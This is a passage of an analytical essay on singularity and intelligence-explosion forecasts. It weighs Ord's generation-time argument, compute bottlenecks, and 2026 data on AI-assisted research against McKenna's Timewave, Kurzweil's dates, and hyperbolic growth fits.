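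The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general argument in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time needed for one pass through the loop the generation time, and shows that a singularity requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. They fit if each generation is half as long as the one before, like the doublings in Yudkowsky's 1996 example, and improving AI by the same fixed amount in each generation is then enough to reach infinity. If the generations last 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, and there is no singularity however much AI improves in each one.

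Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into 60 months. If no generation can take less than one month, the process reaches that minimum after 17 generations, which take 50 months. It then completes ten more generations in the remaining ten months instead of infinitely many.

Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but these changes would probably soon stop helping unless the underlying model also improved. Developing better ways to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology may take decades. Ord therefore thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while the loop shortened, settle into a faster exponential, and then level off.

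A quantity that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after and so on stays finite on every date, as does a double exponential. No measurement over a limited period can settle whether a singularity is coming, because growth can always speed up or slow down enough afterward to change the outcome. Ord adds that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year and could be dangerous even without a singularity.

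### Computing power and tasks that resist automation

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less. Their claim could therefore hold without a blow-up, but it depends on how soon something else slows the loop.

The most serious candidate is computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill considered the possibility that research effort equals

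K^(2/3) × L^(1/3),

where K is computing power for experiments and L is labour. Doubling the number of artificial researchers while K stays fixed then raises effort by only 26 percent. The effective value of r falls to a third of the original estimate, from 1.39 to 0.46, and the feedback fades. Even their highest central estimate, 1.9, drops to 0.63.

Other formulas set an absolute limit on how much extra labour can achieve. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses one that, with equal weights for computing and labour, becomes

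effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

If ρ is −0.2 and L grows without limit, the second term disappears and effort approaches 2⁵, or 32, times K. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would therefore speed up progress at most about 30-fold. That rules out a blow-up, but at first a single month could bring roughly two and a half years of progress. The discussion also quotes Epoch AI, which knew of no good estimate of how strongly research depends on having both inputs.

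Chan and colleagues reply that researchers may not need ever larger experiments. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and artificial researchers might learn to do this better. But Chan and colleagues accept that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion. More efficient software would not remove the problem, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor, and companies would use the freed compute to train larger models.

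Some research tasks may resist automation. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed and the rest becomes instantaneous, research gets only ten times as fast. The share left to people has to keep shrinking for progress to keep accelerating. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Their model includes research outside software and the extra money that growth makes available. With software research fully automated and 5 percent automation elsewhere, a simple simulation reached a singularity within six years. Chan and colleagues cite this as indirect evidence and say that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. Tom Davidson worked on both papers, so their agreement is not independent support.

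Training a large model is the slowest part of the loop and can take three months or more, which limits how quickly the loop can repeat. Companies can avoid some of this delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training. Data are another possible limit, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In programming and mathematics, AI systems can make up for the shortage by learning from their own attempts, which can be checked quickly. Biology offers fewer quick checks, so very rapid progress in AI research might not bring equally rapid progress in other abilities.

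Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* tries to combine some of these uncertainties. Its model holds computing power constant and caps software efficiency at between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times its level when AI takes over the research. It gives about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and a 20 percent chance of at least ten years. These percentages depend on the ceiling, the initial speed-up and the chance of acceleration, which are largely the modellers' judgements rather than measurements.

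### How much of the research AI did in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. In mid-August, coding agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked.

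None of these numbers is E in the research equation. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that the 3.1 days measure how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. Three agents that try the same bad idea all day count as three days. OpenAI says in *The work now within reach* that people still set the research priorities and judge the results. If that work takes as long as before, it limits how much the agents can speed up the rest.

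The amount of code written is also an unreliable measure. METR (2026) suggested several reasons why researchers with AI might produce far more code without a matching gain in research. AI may use more than twice as many lines to do the same task. It may also speed people up more than twentyfold on code that nobody would have written before and that is only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as their usual work. Some researchers may write more code because they enjoy making things with AI.

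There is also little agreement on how much faster staff have to work before AI progress doubles in speed. METR guessed about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at around five times, and disputes Anthropic's estimate that it would take about ten times the gain the company had observed, or roughly 40 times. Ho and Whitfill's formula, with two-thirds of the weight on computing, gives eight times. The same reported gain in staff productivity can therefore mean that AI research is close to doubling its speed or nowhere near it. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, Anthropic put the overall acceleration "well short of" twofold.

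Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests can't resolve this, because they measure what AI can do and not how much it speeds up the next system's arrival. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably getting closer. To estimate r properly, they want companies to report how they split spending among staff, computing for experiments and computing to run artificial researchers. Ord would add the generation time of each new model.

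Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead. One would randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare how much they discover, which would directly test whether labour can replace computing power. But testing whether discoveries made on small models carry over to the largest ones would require training a model at the largest scale, which few organisations outside the leading AI companies could afford.

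## How the forecasts compare

The models of AI research give a waiting time but no calendar date, whereas Terence McKenna predicted the hour when history would end. The tables compare these two cases with the other five, showing first how each date was obtained and then how each forecast has fared.

| Case | Quantity | How people measure it | Curve | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
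| Timewave | Novelty | No agreed measure | Fractal wave built from the I Ching | Chosen, first from Hiroshima, then to match the Maya calendar |
| Population equation | People alive | Historical estimates and censuses | Hyperbola | Fitted |
| World output | Value produced in a year | Population times income per person | Hyperbola, with added swings or random shocks | Fitted |
| Kurzweil | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Prices and speeds of computers | Exponential or double exponential | Threshold |
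| Milestone lists | Turning points per year | One divided by the gap between chosen events | Hyperbola | Fitted |
| AI measurements | Length of tasks, test scores, papers | Tests and counts | Exponential, hyperbola or logistic curve | Fitted, or a threshold |
| AI research models | Quality of AI software | Computing needed for a given performance | Hyperbola if feedback is strong enough | Derived from the strength of the feedback |

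| Case | Endpoint | Stated uncertainty | Proposed cause | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timewave | 21 December 2012 | A "cloud" of unstated width | An attractor at the end of time | Failed |
| Population equation | 13 November 2026 | 5.5 years either way | Cooperation among more people | Failed, with growth falling behind since the 1970s |
| World output | 2047 (Roodman), 2052 (Johansen and Sornette) | 16 and 10 years either way | Feedback between output, people and ideas | Growth of 3 percent, where Roodman's curve needs 8.6 |
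| Kurzweil | 2029 and 2045 | No range | Each technology helps to build the next | AI far advanced, computing prices behind |
| Milestone lists | 2027 and 2029 (Korotayev) | No range | Feedback between population and invention | Open, and dependent on what counts as a milestone |
| AI measurements | November 2025 to July 2034 | Mostly none | Mostly none | Three dates passed, 2034 open |
| AI research models | 16.7 months after AI takes over the research | From about a month either way to several years | AI improving AI | The waiting time has not begun |

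The margins of error, given in years, cover errors in fitting a curve but not the chance that growth follows a different curve. The population equation failed because growth stopped following its curve. Population is no longer heading for infinity on any date, so no margin in years could have covered the failure.

### McKenna beside Kurzweil

McKenna and Ray Kurzweil give similar accounts of history, in which each stage takes less time than the last and the present generation lives near the end. St John reports that McKenna, in the late 1990s, thought twenty years now produced as much novelty as a billion years had five billion years ago. Kurzweil similarly claims 20,000 years of progress in one century. Both published dates about four decades ahead, McKenna choosing 2012 in 1975 and Kurzweil choosing 2045 in 2005.

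Kurzweil's and McKenna's forecasts differ more in their evidence than in their stories. People who disagree about the price of computing in 1996 can look it up, but they have no such record of how novel the year was. *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts that Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue confirmed his forecast in 1997 by beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. McKenna also found the match fascinating, especially Kasparov's sense that he was facing a scheming mind, but its result could not count for or against the Timewave.

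New data can also change the date in Kurzweil's method. If computing keeps improving at the steady pace he now describes, it won't reach the threshold he set in 2005 until 2073, and anyone with a list of computer prices can repeat the calculation. New historical facts don't change the Timewave's zero date until somebody decides which event should mark a descent, as Peter Meyer had to do after 2012. Despite this difference, McKenna and Kurzweil responded similarly to contrary evidence. McKenna kept his theory after the forecast he offered as a test in 1996 failed, and Kurzweil has kept 2045 although computing is behind schedule.

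A delay in Kurzweil's forecast is visible early because his argument includes dated steps. For example, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a brain in the early 2020s, and a reader could see that prediction fail more than twenty years before 2045. Transistor costs are another warning sign. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer on Intel's board, told Adam Becker, who wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*, that the cost per transistor has risen in the latest generations, though the number of transistors in the most advanced systems is still growing exponentially. McKenna's most dramatic cycles, by contrast, were due to begin 384 days and then six days before the end, so much of his forecast could not fail until the last year.

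Unlike the Timewave, Kurzweil's curve has no built-in end, though critics sometimes give it one. Bess's *Appendix L* starts from Kurzweil's claim that all the progress of the twentieth century amounts to twenty years at the pace of 2000. The same amount of progress would next take 14 years, and then seven. Bess keeps halving until, after fifteen steps, a century's progress fits into about eight hours. This absurd result comes from the repeated halving, which produces a hyperbola, the curve von Foerster used. Kurzweil says instead that the pace of progress doubles every decade. At that rate, successive portions take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The fifteenth still takes about eleven months, and the sequence continues without an end date.

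### What McKenna said about computers and AI

The Terence McKenna Archives' *Terence McKenna Interviewed in ‘Critique’ Magazine (1989)* reproduces a November 1988 interview in which McKenna already used the word "singularity", meaning the end of life in three-dimensional space and of everything familiar. He could have taken the word from Vernor Vinge, who had used it for superhuman intelligence since 1983, but he could equally have taken it from physics, since he often compared the end of time to a black hole. He does not appear to have commented on Vinge's use of the word.

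Machines became more important in McKenna's talks in the late 1990s. Esalen's (2026) summary of his August 1997 talk there describes him imagining a newly conscious AI that asks what it is. McKenna (1998) said in *Future of Art* that the Internet had made the world's computers "telepathic", and that an AI that awoke there could take as much processing power as it needed and might do in "a long morning" what had taken people 100,000 years. He credited the roboticist Hans Moravec with warning that we may not know what hit us. He also said that AI "may be upon us without warning" in a discussion that year with the biologist Rupert Sheldrake and the mathematician Ralph Abraham, published as *1998, UC Santa Cruz*.

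McKenna also used Kurzweil's kind of evidence. He said that a computer that would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 1950 now cost $800, and he saw no sign of the trend slowing. He reckoned that people run at about 100 cycles a second and a fast computer at 400 million, so someone copied into a computer could live a whole life several times over in ten minutes, though his figures give 76 years, or one long life. He used neither comparison to calculate a date.

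McKenna gave a rough date for the arrival of machine intelligence. *Terence McKenna's Last Trip* (Davis, 2000), a profile written shortly before his death, reports that he expected something autonomous to emerge online within 10 or 20 years, a period that includes 2012. But in the conversations behind the profile, recorded in *Interview with Erik Davis* (Davis, 1999), he also imagined the next century as an age of huge spacecraft on 80-year orbits around the solar system, which is hard to reconcile with history stopping in 2012.

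McKenna's circle overlapped with Silicon Valley's. Davis writes that McKenna mixed with the virtual reality designers Brenda Laurel and Jaron Lanier, and Terence McKenna Archives' *Random Item #21* records a 1991 event at which he and Lanier both spoke. Davis also reports that Mitchell Kapor, who later bet against Kurzweil's 2029 forecast, credited "recreational chemicals" with some of his insights as a programmer. The Extropians, a group of Californian futurists, listed psychoactive drugs alongside AI among their magazine's subjects in 1988, and Kurzweil quoted their co-founder Max More in 2005. McKenna and Kurzweil therefore had some of the same readers, but none of these contacts suggests that either man based his date on the other's.

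### Accelerationist writers

Accelerationists want to speed up technological and economic change, or think that nobody can stop it. The British philosopher Nick Land wrote in his 1994 essay "Meltdown" of a "technocapital singularity" in which markets and machines speed each other up. The essay mostly describes a trend, but one sentence lists the years 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the one before, from 256 years down to one, so the series converges on 2012.

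Land calls the curve logistic, although gaps that keep halving produce a hyperbola. He gives no measurements for these years, and all the later ones follow from the first year and the first gap by repeated halving. Starting in 1550 with the same gap would have put the endpoint at 2062, so the agreement with McKenna's year is not further evidence for that year.

Effective accelerationism began online in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. He and his allies argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to organize itself into forms that capture and use more energy, with life, markets and AI as successive examples. They want civilization to use ever more energy, but their founding texts set no date for reaching any particular level. The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023 cites Land and Kurzweil's law of accelerating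 returns, but does not mention Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity.

Even if the thermodynamic argument were sound, it could not be used to predict a date, because it describes a tendency without specifying how fast it proceeds. It also would not establish that people should encourage that tendency. Effective accelerationists avoid missing a deadline by not setting one, but they also give governments and companies no idea how long they have to prepare.

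### The charge of prophecy

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has argued since 2006 that Moravec and Kurzweil borrow the structure of their claims from Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, as Geraci and Robinson recount in the journal *Zygon*. Apocalyptic believers see the present world as deeply flawed, expect a perfect one to replace it soon and hope to enter it in new bodies. In Geraci's comparison, machines provide the new world and the new bodies.

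Kurzweil keeps fifty boxes of his dead father's letters, music and bills, and hopes an AI will use them to re-create his father. In 2024 he told an audience that some of them would live for five hundred years, because from about 2029 medicine would add more than a year of life for every year that passed. In 2009 he had predicted that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty, which did not happen.

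McKenna would probably not have disputed that his thinking was eschatological, meaning concerned with the last things. In a 1984 talk, *New Maps of Hyperspace* (McKenna, 1989), he called the dream of escaping from history "eschatological". In 1999 he told Davis that he had an "eschatological vein" in his personality and assumed that history was a story with a happy ending.

The comparison with religion fits other forecasters much less well. Three of the forecasts offer no salvation: von Foerster's equation ends in a crush, Johansen and Sornette thought a severe recession might follow their singularity, and one of Roodman's simulations ends with no output at all. In 1986, Vinge called it an ironic accident that religious excitement about the year 2000 should coincide with what he considered objective evidence. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he said the Singularity was "not at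 all a sure thing". The novelist David Brin, in *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, said it depended on whether societies could hold together. The likeness is incomplete even for Kurzweil. Geraci and Robinson cite the theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who found that advocates of a posthuman future were at odds with most of what Christianity promises.

Bess objects that nobody can verify or falsify a story about the purpose of the cosmos, whether Hegel's, Teilhard's or Kurzweil's, because nobody can stand outside history and see the whole of it. That objection is fair for claims about purpose, but people can check Kurzweil's claims about the price of computing, and in 2029 they will be able to check his forecast for AI.

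A forecast can also resemble a prophecy and still be right. In early 2020 Becker saw an anonymous post predicting that the United States would have hundreds of thousands of coronavirus cases by the end of March. It seemed too dramatic to be true, but he looked for a mistake and found none, and the forecast was roughly right. The philosopher David Chalmers told him that machine intelligence will grow rapidly if AI reaches human level and hardware keeps improving exponentially. Someone who rejects that conclusion has to dispute one of the premises, not just call it religious. Becker does dispute them, with evidence about the limits of chips.

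The resemblance is still a reason to look closely at any choice that a forecaster's hopes could influence. Those hopes can affect which threshold seems important, though not recorded data such as the price of a computer in 1990. Kurzweil never explained why the Singularity requires a billion times the capacity of all human brains. The long record of failed doomsday predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have been left to record a correct one.

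### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

Kevin Kelly proposed in 2007 that people who make hopeful predictions about technology tend to choose the latest date at which they still expect to be alive. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, partly after the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who had noticed that colleagues hoping to copy their minds into computers expected this to become possible when they were about seventy.

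The table tests the idea on forecasters from the preceding cases. I. J. Good's date comes from a 1962 essay in which he expected that by 1978 there would be a computer able to design a better one, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Endpoint | Years ahead | Age he would reach that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 1909 | 1921 | 12 | 83 |
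| Henry Adams | 1909 | 2025 | 116 | 187 |
| Heinz von Foerster | 1960 | 2026 | 66 | 115 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | 1978 | 16 | 62 |
| Terence McKenna | 1975 | 2012 | 37 | 66 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | 2023 | 30 | 79 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | 40 | 97 |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | 2007 | 2040 | 33 | 77 |

Five of the eight dates fall within an ordinary long life for the forecaster. Von Foerster's does not, but Kelly's rule does not apply to it because he was predicting a disaster. Kurzweil would need unusual luck or better medicine to reach 2045. The year 2029 matters more for his own survival, because he expects medicine to start outpacing ageing that year, when he will turn 81.

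Eight famous dates are too few to establish a rule, and readers may remember mainly the forecasts that concern their own lifetimes. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested Kelly's claim on a collection of 95 predictions of human-level AI. If Kelly were right, a 30-year-old forecaster should name a date about 50 years away, and a 70-year-old a date about 10 years away. They found no such pattern, but more than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years ahead. This suggests that forecasters tend to choose dates close enough to interest people but too far away to check soon.

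McKenna, who died twelve years before the date he had forecast, made the connection with death himself. At his 1996 workshop, he said that people who found the end of the world improbable should remember that their own world would certainly end, whether in ten minutes or fifty years. By November 1999 he was seriously ill, and he told Davis that he did not want to "do something stupid like die" before finding out what the Internet would become.

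### Whether agreement between dates is evidence

Several of the forecasts fall within the same few decades: 2026 for population, 2027 and 2029 for milestones, 2045 for Kurzweil, and 2047 and 2052 for economic and population growth. This agreement would be impressive if the forecasters had worked independently.

The Timewave shows that forecasts that agree may not be independent. An article reproduced in the Terence McKenna Archives' *Terence McKenna Birthday Raffle Acquisitions (2017)* notes that McKenna, the writer Robert Anton Wilson and the Maya calendar all pointed to the same date. But McKenna had moved his date to match the calendar, and Wilson had been writing about McKenna's theory since 1977.

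Suppose that several forecasts each have a typical error of s years and that any two of their errors have a correlation of c. The typical error of the average of k forecasts is then

s × √(c + (1 − c)/k).

If five forecasts have a typical error of 20 years each and their errors are independent, their average is off by about 9 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the average is off by about 18 years, and adding a thousand more forecasts of the same kind hardly reduces the error.

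The actual correlation between the forecasts is unknown, but it is probably high because several of them use overlapping data. The early figures for world output mostly reflect population, and Johansen and Sornette also based their date largely on population. Korotayev derived one of his dates from Modis's milestones, and Kurzweil used them in one of his charts.

The forecasters also use the same kind of curve. Without shocks or decay, a curve with B between Roodman's 0.55 and the ordinary hyperbola's 1 reaches infinity 20 to 91 years after its growth rate reaches 2 to 5 percent a year. Modern populations and economies have often grown at about those rates, so a forecaster who fits a hyperbola to them will usually get a date within a century, whether or not growth is hyperbolic.

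Selective lists make the forecasts appear to agree more closely than they do. The same methods have also produced dates of 1981 and 2004 from milestones, 2022 from one series of world output, and 2078 and 2175 from population. Such lists also tend to drop dates that have passed, as Meyer's did with 2005 and 2010, so the dates that remain are still in the future.

The forecasters also disagree about what will happen. Sandberg classifies Kurzweil's Singularity as accelerating change, Sornette's as a crisis brought on by complexity, and Modis's as the point where growth begins to slow. Kurzweil and Korotayev both name 2029, but Kurzweil expects human-level AI and even faster change, while Korotayev expects a long slowdown.

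Kurzweil's date of 2029 and METR's measurements are a better case of agreement. The measurements suggest that between mid-2028 and the end of 2029, AI systems are on course to become able to complete tasks that take a person a working year. Kurzweil chose his date in 1999, before the measurements existed, and METR did not use his computer prices. But a working year is only one possible threshold, and METR requires only a 50 percent success rate.
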